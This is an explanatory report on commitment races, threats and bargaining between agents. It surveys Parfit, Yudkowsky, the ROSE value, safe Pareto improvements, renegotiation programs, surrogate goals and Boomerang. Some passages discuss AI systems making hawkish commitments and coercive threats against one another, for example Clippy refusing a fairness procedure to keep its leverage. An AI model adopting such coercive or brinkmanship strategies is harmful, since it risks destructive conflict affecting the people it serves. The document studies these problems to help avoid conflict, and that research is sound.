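A threatener's fair gain from a pure threat is zero, and the simplest policy is never to give in. A target that knows the threatener's payoffs can sometimes be less strict. Suppose a threatener demands $6 and would have to spend $4 to carry out the threat. If the target pays with probability *p*, the threatener expects 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4, which is a loss when *p* is below 0.4. The target could therefore pay up to two times in five without making the threat profitable. A target that doesn't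 know the threatener's costs can't do this calculation, and supporters of the approach advise it to refuse.

Dai saw a problem with that advice. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, even though a boulder has no payoffs, and should do the same for an animal too simple to predict anyone. Agents therefore have a reason to make themselves look like boulders or animals. Similarly, a designer in Dai's three-program game could submit a CDT agent that looked as if nobody had chosen it.

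The reply was that the driver should ask why the boulder is there. Swerving for a natural boulder doesn't lead to more boulders. But if someone pushed it into the road because drivers swerve, or turned themselves into a boulder for that reason, the driver should treat it like any other threat. This distinction is right in principle, but it requires the driver to know the boulder's history, which a clever threatener would conceal.

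### Parfit's coconut

Parfit's own example is about a threatener who doesn't foresee a refusal. He imagined people who can't deceive one another and never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out threats even at a loss. This person could refuse to cooperate unless given the largest share, and the others would have to agree. A more ruthless threat-fulfiller could enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's answer was for the others to become *threat-ignorers*, who ignore threats even when doing so will be worse for them, because nobody gains by threatening a person who visibly won't respond.

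In his story, two people share a desert island, and one is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb. The other works as a slave until he manages to become a threat-ignorer. Then the threat-fulfiller briefly forgets this change and demands a coconut that the other has just picked. The threat-ignorer refuses, although he knows the threat is real, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, because the refusal was disastrous for the man and did nobody any good. The man had good reason to acquire the disposition, and even to believe that acting on it was rational, but this didn't show that the belief was true. Parfit called such cases "rational irrationality".

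David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) traces several versions of this view. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent acquired it for good reasons, and he accepted that this meant refusing to give up the coconut. He later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition had made life go better. Parfit then supposed that the threat-ignorer would have died long ago without his disposition, and that a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has still done him good on balance, so Gauthier's revised view implies that he should die rather than give up a coconut, even though he is minutes from rescue.

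Gauthier could instead say that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting, but that would make it harder for him to show that keeping promises is rational. Being trustworthy is most useful during negotiations. Once the other side has done its part, someone who can break a promise secretly might do better by ceasing to be trustworthy just long enough to break it.

Parfit also adapted Schelling's example of a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats are useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, since the robber already knows what the drug does, but on Gauthier's view the burning is rational because the madness is useful.

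Yudkowsky and Dai's theories give a more specific reason to refuse than Gauthier's does. If the threatener based its decision on a prediction of the agent's response, the agent's choice about whether to refuse also determines what the threatener predicted. One participant in the discussion of Soto's argument added that an agent facing a committed opponent may itself be part of that opponent's prediction, in which case refusing could prevent the real opponent from ever committing.

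That reason doesn't apply on the island, because the owner of the bomb forgot to predict anything. A timeless agent that knew this could hand over the coconut without inviting more threats. But if a threatener could make himself forget on purpose, forgetting would be another way to go logically first, and he would get the coconut every time from agents that made this exception.

### Agents that disagree about what is fair

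All these calculations assume that the responder knows what is fair. Two agents may honestly disagree about this, and each may see the other's idea of fairness as an attempt at exploitation. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a way for them to reach a deal without rewarding either for a biased standard.

Yudkowsky used a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If both cooperate throughout, they get (12,12), and if both defect throughout, they get (8,8). Suppose the second agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the first always cooperates. That would give (9,14), which is better for both than (8,8). Yudkowsky thought the first agent should still refuse, since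 otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it only that deal.

Suppose the second agent sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. If the first agent accepted that outcome, other agents would have a reason to adopt standards that favoured them. But the first agent can safely accept (10,11), because the second then gets 11, less than the 12 it would get under the first agent's standard. The second agent can also accept (10,11), because the first gets 10, less than the 11 the second thinks it deserved. Both do better than by defecting throughout.

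In general, each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists outcomes that are worse for itself and at least a little worse for the other, such as (100,100), (98,99) and (96,98). The two lists will usually meet somewhere, unless one agent's standard is extremely skewed. An agent that follows this procedure never lets the other profit from a disagreement about fairness. The procedure doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome or define what is fair. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" standard of fairness, because the units in which an agent measures its payoffs are arbitrary and equal numbers don't necessarily mean equal shares. Trading on a smaller scale at a less fair price also won't deter the other agent if it can make the same trade with someone else.

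Stuart Armstrong suggested a more efficient version in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example, the outcome would be (11,12) instead of (10,11). But the second agent would get 12 however much it claimed, so it would lose nothing by claiming more. If even a few agents were willing to accept a bad deal, everyone would have a reason to make extreme claims in case they met one. When two agents with extreme claims met, they would waste most of what they could have shared. Yudkowsky's small penalty at each step is meant to prevent this, and it has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of meeting an agent that gives in.

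*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 idea for games with any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't count as exploitation. The players still have to supply their own standards of fairness.

The ROSE value, a bargaining rule from 2022, is an attempt to supply the standard itself. Its inventor began with games in which players can pay each other. Under an earlier rule for such games, a player could get a larger share by building a device that destroyed the others' payoffs and threatening to use it. Under the ROSE value, such devices, however strong, don't change anyone's share. The version for more than two players also gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others worked against it.

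One reader tested the rule on a baker who has already made some bread and can either hand it over or throw it away. Throwing it away would gain him nothing, so under the ROSE value the customer pays about a cent, and a baker who spent $1 on ingredients makes a loss. He can avoid this by calling the customer before he bakes and agreeing on $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 when she does. A rule that protects customers from threats to waste bread can therefore leave bakers with a loss, unless both parties treat the deal as one they made before the baking.

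The ROSE value also leaves some questions open. Its inventor showed that no other answer was possible, but just for the special case in which one player can act freely and the other can only pay. Some games have several ROSE outcomes, so the players still have to bargain over which to choose. The inventor also suspected that certain conditional threats could get around the ROSE value.

### When the other agent doesn't back down

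Soto shared the intuition that an agent shouldn't always make the best response to a commitment, but he doubted that sticking to a standard of fairness would persuade the other agent to adopt it. That agent might punish any standard too far from its own.

Two agents that both follow Yudkowsky's rule can do this to each other without meaning any harm. Suppose A thinks the fair split of $10 is $5 each, and B thinks it is $4 for A and $6 for B. If B proposes its split, A accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so A expects about $3.33 and B about $5. If A proposes an even split, B thinks A is asking for $1 too much and accepts with a probability just under 4/5, so each expects about $4. Each would do slightly better by proposing the other's split. Both therefore have a small reason to give way, but the rule doesn't settle which of them should.

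Another participant replied to Soto that an agent should treat its choice of decision theory as a strategic move. Alice can write a program that first looks for an agreement and, if it finds none, holds Bob's payoff a little below what she considers his fair share. Bob's best response is to write a program that accepts her standard of fairness. Soto answered that this depends on the agents' prior beliefs. Bob can write the same kind of program with his own standard, and then each is waiting for the other to make the best response.

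Anthony DiGiovanni, who has studied how AI systems might come into conflict, developed this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argued that a fair policy solves the problem only if nearly all agents adopt it or if the others choose their demands in response to it. An agent that adopts the policy refuses to adjust to the others, to avoid being exploited, so it can't be confident that they will adjust to it. They may have committed to a large demand before learning anything about the agent, because they thought it would probably yield.

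In Chicken, whether refusals deter an agent from committing to Straight depends heavily on that belief. If the agent expects everyone it meets to look first, with a share *s* responding by going Straight with probability *q* and the rest always Swerving, its expected payoff from committing is 4(1 − *s*) + 4*s*(1 − *q*) = 4 − 4*sq*. This is below 3, the payoff from looking, only if *sq* is greater than 1/4. If *s* is 1/2, *q* has to be above 1/2, which doubles the expected loss from refusing compared with *s* = 1. If *s* is below 1/4, the agent will commit even if those who refuse are certain to crash. The rule keeps the expected loss from refusing small, so its refusals deter only an agent that expects to meet almost no one who always Swerves.

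DiGiovanni found a related problem with Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure. In his example, a friendly AI faces Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips. Clippy doesn't think a fight would be very damaging and is confident that the friendly AI would back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, the friendly AI will know that a disagreement can no longer lead to disaster, and may demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to take part. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder to prove than an ordinary commitment.

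A reader of DiGiovanni's post thought agents that failed to commit to good policies would end up with fewer resources and gradually disappear. DiGiovanni replied that agents benefit when others see their policy and treat them well because of it, so a fair demand brings no such benefit if the other side commits before it can see the policy. He expected hawkish demands to be less common than fair ones, because more agents will accept a fair demand, but he didn't think this made conflict negligible.

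Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that sensible agents would probably handle these cases well. He had described commitment races as a problem for consequentialists, and by his definition an agent that refuses $4 when the alternative is nothing isn't a consequentialist. He worried that people might build AI systems that follow the standard theories, which recommend the best response to whatever other agents do. A system might also get caught in a race before it was mature enough to adopt something better.

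Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a constraint against being exploited, backed by a test that it applied to every option it considered. DiGiovanni objected that potential exploiters might adopt their own constraint against compromising. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, although others may still harm it at a loss to themselves. They largely agreed, but DiGiovanni thought this left the hard part unsolved. An agent that carries out a costly threat isn't necessarily foolish, because the commitment may have looked worthwhile when the agent made it.

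Dai was less sure than either Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo that a good solution existed even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and had made little progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or mixes racing with trading. Yudkowsky granted that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem. He had meant to describe what a solution should look like and to rule out some naive ones, not to derive one from first principles.

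Dai also doubted that AI systems would learn the right behaviour from people, since governments often negotiate with terrorists and film heroes usually give in when a villain takes a hostage. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. This is somewhat reassuring for agents under a government, but two programs meeting for the first time may have nobody to enforce a similar ban.

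### Refusing to look

An agent could also avoid pressure by not finding out what the other has committed to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that another agent's commitment can't influence an agent that hasn't simulated it. An agent can therefore take as long as it likes to choose a sensible commitment, provided that it finishes before looking at the other's and doesn't use so much computing power that others can't read the result.

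In the post's example, two agents divide a pie by each committing to a share without looking. If each claims 49 percent, there is no conflict. If each claims 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percent of the pie for every percent its own share falls short of 51. The final share *x* satisfies *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so each ends up with 47 percent. The extra punishment has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's penalty. Without it, an agent could claim 70 percent in the hope of meeting one that asked for only 30, and still keep 49 percent against one that asked for 51.

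The agents lose little if their claims overlap slightly, but they can lose everything if the overlap is large. If both claim a share *c*, the same calculation gives each of them 200 − 3*c* percent of the pie. Two claims of 60 percent leave each agent with 20 percent, and two claims of two thirds leave them with nothing. The post's proposal therefore depends on the agents guessing each other's claims fairly well without looking, which its author expected superintelligent agents to manage.

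The author soon became less confident. In a note of 13 April 2025, the author acknowledged that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately, and put the chance that the solution worked at 75 percent. Soto had raised the same problem for drivers in Chicken. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and conceded that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

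The flaw concerns a rock with an ultimatum written on it, meaning an agent that has fixed its demand and can't negotiate. Suppose agents resolve to refuse such rocks, except those that became rocks without knowing about this exception. Becoming a rock would then work for any agent that didn't know it would work. Agents would again do better by committing in ignorance, as the owner of the bomb would by forgetting who he was threatening. The exception can seem harmless despite this flaw, because it avoids some pointless fights and can't have encouraged anyone it applies to.

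A commenter on the post had offered a different reason to refuse. On this view, the refusal targets the earlier decision to become a rock, not the rock itself. If many rocks turn out to be former agents that hid their origins, others will grow suspicious of all rocks, and the disguise will stop working. The author came to think this might be the better account, but was less certain that races would end fairly. For this account to work, a refusal must influence agents too simple to simulate the agent refusing. The author thought this might be possible if complex agents make decisions partly through simple reasoning that others can imagine.

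Not looking also makes it harder to discourage unfair demands. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a game in which one player claims resources and the other sees the claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs even though the players know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the responder's view is noisier. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant knows what the responder saw, but may not be able to when that information is private. A responder that never looks can't accept fair demands while refusing unfair ones, so the demander has nothing to gain by being fair.

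Kokotajlo suggested a more limited form of not looking. An agent could keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but put off thinking about what particular opponents might commit to until it had adopted a good policy. This might help if most agents were equally careful. It wouldn't stop an opponent that had already made an incompatible demand, and the agent would still need a way to keep the resulting conflict from becoming a disaster.

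## Commitments that can be revised or that limit the damage

Refusing an unfair demand deters the other agent only if that agent expected the refusal before it committed. Otherwise the two end up in conflict. Several proposals therefore leave open who commits first, and try to make a conflict less damaging or let agents back out before it happens.

### Why a softer crash can be worse

Making crashes less harmful can leave both agents worse off. In the game where each agent either commits to Straight or looks first, the agents get 3 each if both look. With a crash payoff of 0, each commits half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.

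Suppose padded bumpers raise the crash payoff to 0.5. If the other agent commits with probability *c*, committing now has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *c*) + 0.5*c*, and looking has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *c*) + *c*. The two are equal when *c* is 2/3, and each agent then expects only 5/3. Each crash does less harm, but the agents now crash in 4/9 of encounters instead of 1/4.

If the agents had kept committing half the time, the padding would have raised their average payoff from 2 to 2.125. So padding helps only if it doesn't change how they play. Raising the crash payoff further doesn't solve this until a crash is nearly as good as cooperating. If both agents adjust in the same way, they do worse with any crash payoff between 0 and 2 than with a crash payoff of 0.

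### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that are certain to do this, even when nobody can predict how the game would otherwise have gone.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to play well, though it doesn't know what the commission will do. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because a country with an army can invade one without. Both therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

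The parliaments can do better by forbidding their commissions to raise an army and telling them to treat a clash between two leaders as though it were as bad as the war. Apart from the labels, each commission then faces the same choice as before, so it should demand the desert in exactly the cases where it would have demanded it with an army. But if both demand it, the result is a harmless dispute. Neither parliament has to estimate how likely the war was.

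Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G, and let *u* give the original players' payoffs from an outcome. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty, *u*(Π(G′)) ≥ *u*(Π(G)) for every player. The representatives may pursue different payoffs from the ones *u* measures. In the padded-bumper example, the drivers would tell their representatives to count a crash as 0. The representatives would then commit half the time, as before, and the drivers would average 2.125.

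Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if and only if the outcomes of the two games can be matched so that two conditions hold. Whenever the representatives would have reached some outcome in G, they must reach one of its matches in G′, and every match must be at least as good for all the original players. We can therefore check for a safe Pareto improvement by asking which games the representatives play alike, without knowing how they will play them.

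The paper assumes that representatives never choose an act that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an act doesn't change what they do. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the units and zero points of the payoffs. Even with these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game.

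A country that disarmed unconditionally would invite invasion, so each parliament tells its commission to play the new game if the other commission has identical instructions, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every safe Pareto improvement is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided that each player already gets at least as much in the original game as it could secure if the others worked against it.

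Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. Suppose one player's robot steals from a shared resource, so the other player's robot wastes effort guarding it. If the first player commits their robot not to steal, the other robot can stop guarding. The robots also have to choose between two projects, and each player prefers a different one. To keep the commitment from changing that choice, the first player adjusts the payoffs their robot pursues.

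A player who can make such a commitment could try to go first and take the larger share instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it clearly worse off, as people often do in the ultimatum game. An agent benefits from a reputation for both resisting coercion and accepting safe Pareto improvements.

### Redirecting a threat

The target of a threat can also limit the damage by giving the threatener something harmless to attack. For example, the guards of a caravan that bandits often rob at gunpoint could commit to treating toy guns exactly like real ones. They would surrender to a toy gun as often as to a real one, and anyone hit by a foam dart would lie down and play dead until the robbery was over. Bandits who would rather not kill, or who find toys cheaper, could then use toy guns. If the bandits kept using real guns, the guards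 would be no worse off than before.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), calls the general version a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal whose loss would not harm the original agent, and the successor concedes to threats against that goal as readily as to equally credible threats against the original one. If the successor concedes slightly more readily to threats against the new goal, the threatener has a reason to target it instead. If neither side changes how much it demands, both then lose less when the threatener carries out a threat.

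That condition can fail, because people who would never have held up the caravan with real guns might do so with toy ones. The guards would then lose to robbers more often, even though fewer of them would die. Vojtěch Kovařík raised this objection, arguing that the improvement is safe only if the original players hold many other things constant.

The argument for choosing any particular safe Pareto improvement also has a gap. As DiGiovanni explains, Oesterheld has pointed out that a new game can be certain to be better than the original without being better than every other set of instructions. A parliament that accepts the disarmed game might still wonder whether some third game would suit it better.

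### Programs that renegotiate

The two parliaments put no probabilities on what their commissions will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who do assign such probabilities and submit whichever program they expect to do best. Their beliefs may be wrong, so they may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 and the second 1, Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person believes that the other's program will probably ask for its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that always chooses its own owner's favourite. Each therefore submits a program that always chooses its owner's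 favourite slot, and they don't meet.

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and adds a way out of such failures:

1. If the opponent isn't a renegotiation program, it plays its default.
2. If the opponent is one, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they act as their defaults would have done.

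If both assistants propose Slot 3 whenever their defaults disagree, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

A renegotiation program changes its behaviour only if the opponent makes the same demands of it as it would have made of the default program. An opponent that asks for more because it has met a renegotiator therefore loses the chance to renegotiate. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), considers a program without this safeguard, which lowers its demand whenever it finds the opponent's demand incompatible. An opponent who knows this has a reason to demand more, so its designer may prefer a program that never adjusts.

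DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well in expectation with some renegotiation program as with any program that doesn't renegotiate. The main assumption is that players don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't reach a deal, the opponent must treat a renegotiator exactly as it would have treated the renegotiator's default program alone. This seems reasonable, because without a deal the renegotiator behaves exactly like its default.

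### Which improvement to choose

Two renegotiators can still disagree over which improvement to make. The person who prefers Slot 1 wants every failed meeting moved there, and the other person wants it moved to Slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noted that choosing among safe Pareto improvements can bring back the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. The first person's program can accept Slot 1 and everything that is no better than Slot 1 for either person, which includes Slot 3. If the second program does the same with Slot 2, the sets overlap at Slot 3. If the second program accepts Slot 1, the first person still gets a payoff of 3. The programs need a common rule for choosing from the overlap, but neither person has a reason to prefer one rule to another,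 because each can adjust their set to suit the rule.

The sets also have to depend on the opponent. If a program accepted the fallback from everyone, the rule might choose the fallback when the program could have got something better. The program therefore adds the fallback to its set only against opponents that would otherwise leave someone with less.

With such programs, each player can be sure of at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting and 1 for each driver in Chicken, where a driver gets 1 by Swerving while the other goes Straight. If both defaults always go Straight, the drivers could each get an expected payoff of 1 from a shared lottery in which both Swerve one time in three and otherwise crash.

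The guarantee therefore ensures that each driver does no worse than if it had given in completely, but it is well below the 3 that each would get if both Swerved. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general. In any game where the players' interests partly conflict, they can have beliefs that keep them from improving on this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

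The fallback is low for the same reason that Yudkowsky's responder sometimes refuses an unfair offer. Suppose a driver offered to replace every crash with both drivers Swerving. An opponent that always went Straight would get 4 if the driver Swerved and 3 if it didn't, so it would never have a reason to concede. If the fallback is worth only 1, the opponent gets no more by clashing than by conceding.

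The result also requires that the players submit their programs at the same time, that every program finishes running, and that each program can read the other's code and recognise whether it renegotiates. When two programs have the same expected payoff, players must prefer the one more willing to renegotiate. They must also believe that offering the fallback will at most lead an opponent to offer similar fallbacks of its own.

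### When safety encourages higher demands

Renegotiation can't make two given programs worse off, but designers who expect it may submit more aggressive programs. In the commit-or-look game, suppose renegotiation turns every crash into the guaranteed payoff of 1 each. Committing is then at least as good as looking whatever the other agent does, and better if the other agent might look. If both agents therefore always commit, each gets 1, half of the expected payoff of 2 they had when a crash was worth 0. If they had kept committing half the time, they would have averaged 2.25.

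DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and describes two conditions an agent might impose before taking part. *Participation independence* requires the other agent to demand no more than it would have if the first agent had refused. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the first agent would refuse.

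An agent that always commits because it expects others to renegotiate can satisfy participation independence, since it would also commit against an agent that refused to renegotiate. It violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have committed only half the time if it had expected a refusal. When it meets an agent that has committed and won't renegotiate, both crash and get 0.

When all the programs are submitted at once, participation independence holds automatically. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, it is enough to make each agent prefer renegotiating. DiGiovanni isn't sure whether agents also need foreknowledge independence. The calculation above suggests that they have good reason to want it, because without it they can lose more from the prospect of renegotiating than they gain from the crashes it prevents.

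### Where the work stands

DiGiovanni published the agenda in April 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. The agenda lists three assumptions that researchers would like to relax.

First, the argument assumes that all agents commit at the same time. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check that more carefully, since an agent that announces its commitment early might influence the others. Second, the assumptions about beliefs may be too strong. An agent might crudely judge opponents by whether they renegotiate at all, and demand more from those that do. The published algorithm also offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though nobody has confirmed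 it formally. Third, agents must be able to verify what another program would have done in different circumstances, which may be much harder than checking what it does.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a less technical account of the renegotiation result. In July 2026, its authors softened some statements about how plausible the assumptions are. A later post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* publications discusses three reasons an agent might opt out: to make higher demands, to signal aggressiveness, or to hold out for a different improvement.

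Surrogate goals may also create a new kind of race, because they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will lose something if an opponent carries out a threat against it, which gives it a reason to keep its demands moderate that it wouldn't have if it set its demands first, knowing that its successor would bear the loss. Unlike in a race to commit to Straight, the other side also benefits if the agent adopts the goal early.

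Agents can also lose the option by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. According to the agenda, advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this isn't certain enough to justify leaving the matter to them.

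### Disclosing information on conditions

Some clashes happen because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two countries agree to hold a lottery for some territory instead of fighting a war over it, with each country's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. To set the odds, they need to know how strong each army is. But a country that reveals its defences may help the other side attack.

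In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton studied commitments that make disclosure conditional. Each country could submit a program that reveals its military secrets only if the other country's program will use them solely to set the odds. Because each program can check the other's code before revealing anything, neither country has to disclose first and trust the other to keep its word.

This deals with one cause of conflict but doesn't stop agents from racing to commit. DiGiovanni assumes that agents have already overcome the problem of private information and can make any conditional commitment they like. They may still make incompatible demands, because each has to choose its program without being sure what the other's will do.

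### A commitment that comes back

A protocol called Boomerang gives agents time to withdraw their commitments. The name refers to a game of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel and it flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. Agents make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each arrives. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed.

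Suppose Alice commits to Straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under Boomerang, each has a minute to submit a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw. Only Bob, who committed later, may make his decision depend on Alice's, so he can submit "withdraw if Alice confirms". Alice confirms, so Bob withdraws and Swerves, and they avoid the crash.

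The decisions must stay sealed until the deadline. Otherwise, Alice could announce early that she will never withdraw, which would start another race. Anyone who learns an agent's decision before the deadline can therefore cancel that agent's commitment, so an agent that reveals its decision to an opponent will probably have its commitment cancelled.

In Chicken, a driver could get much the same result by committing to "Swerve if I came second". In more complicated situations, agents may not know in advance which commitments conflict, and the delay gives them time to find out and to find a better deal. In the protocol's example, a driver who goes Straight while the other Swerves gains 10, and a driver who Swerves loses 20 because the car runs into a hedge. Bob could offer to stop, admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 instead of 10,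 and he would lose 1 instead of 20. An extra rule lets Alice make her earlier decision depend on whether Bob keeps this later promise.

Boomerang keeps the race to be first but makes losing it less dangerous. With this report's usual payoffs, suppose both drivers always commit, each is equally likely to be recorded first, and the later one always withdraws. Each then expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 in the original commit-or-look game and 3 if both looked. But the later driver doesn't have to withdraw. Bob could confirm unconditionally because he hopes Alice will be too frightened to do the same, or because he wants to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

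The protocol also works only if agents can't easily commit elsewhere. Alice might publicly state her decision and pay a trusted third party to submit exactly that in sealed form, which would make her statement credible before the deadline. If programs can read each other's code, a program with a built-in determination to go Straight doesn't need to register a commitment. The system can record when a program registers a commitment, but not when a designer built that determination into it.

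### Revising after discovering a new possibility

An agent may also regret a commitment because it overlooked a possibility. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, lets the agent revise its policy when it becomes aware of such a possibility. The agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have looked best with that probability, rather than simply responding to what it now knows.

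Suppose Alice at first thinks that every opponent predicts her policy and plays the best response to it. She expects 4 from committing to Straight and 1 from planning to Swerve. She then realises that some opponents go Straight whatever she does. Let *w* be the probability she should originally have given to facing such an opponent. Going Straight was then worth 4(1 − *w*) and Swerving was worth 1, so she should revise her commitment only if *w* is more than 3/4.

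If a crash gives each driver −98 instead of 0, going Straight was worth 4 − 102*w*, and Alice should revise it when *w* is more than about 3 percent. In either case, the decision depends on the original probability. If that was low enough, Alice goes Straight even when she is certain that the driver in front of her will do the same. Open-mindedness therefore corrects mistakes that come from a lack of imagination, but doesn't guarantee that the agents avoid a crash.

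One critic objected that any ability to revoke a commitment gives up value in Chicken. If the opponent commits while Alice can still change her mind, she may have to Swerve, but the opponent might have given way had it known her commitment was irrevocable. The critic added that, for Alice, an opponent that always goes Straight is no different from an ordinary one that committed first. By staying willing to revise her commitment in case an opponent is stubborn, Alice gives ordinary opponents a reason to become stubborn.

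Supporters replied that an opponent might be stubborn because it has unusual preferences or has committed to a principle of fairness that Alice had never heard of, rather than because it is irrational or strategic. The critic thought she should allow for this from the start by assigning some probability to her model being wrong. The supporters agreed, but this doesn't settle what she should do once she discovers the specific possibility she had missed.

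Revising is worthwhile if opponents became stubborn for reasons unrelated to Alice's willingness to revise. If they became stubborn because of it, she has lost the first-mover advantage. DiGiovanni describes the same difficulty for two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but may expect the other to exploit that promise by demanding more.

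### Postponing thoughts about particular opponents

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent study bargaining in general before thinking about particular opponents. The agent would then delay acquiring the dangerous knowledge, rather than acquire it and revise a commitment afterward. It would first make one cautious change to itself to enforce this order, and could leave every other commitment until it had thought for longer.

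DiGiovanni explains why the order might matter. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Her program might demand more if he reads it first, because reading it suggests that he plans to adapt to her demands. Even if her program can't detect this, she could watch the server herself and submit a more demanding program after he looks. Bob may therefore prefer to choose his program without looking and accept some risk that their demands will clash. Studying bargaining in general doesn't expose him to this kind of response.

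As with other ways of not looking, two agents may still choose incompatible policies or imagine each other by accident. But this proposal is less likely than most alternatives to start a new race, because an agent gains little by rushing through its general studies if it can put off the dangerous questions until it is ready.

Taken too far, however, this caution would rule out the other remedies. If Bob ignored everything about Alice, he would also ignore her offer to renegotiate. DiGiovanni isn't convinced that Bob should ignore the offer to avoid moving second, since it isn't clear why learning about such an offer would leave him worse off. Bob could refuse to learn what Alice demands and still choose a program that accepts a less destructive outcome if their demands clash.
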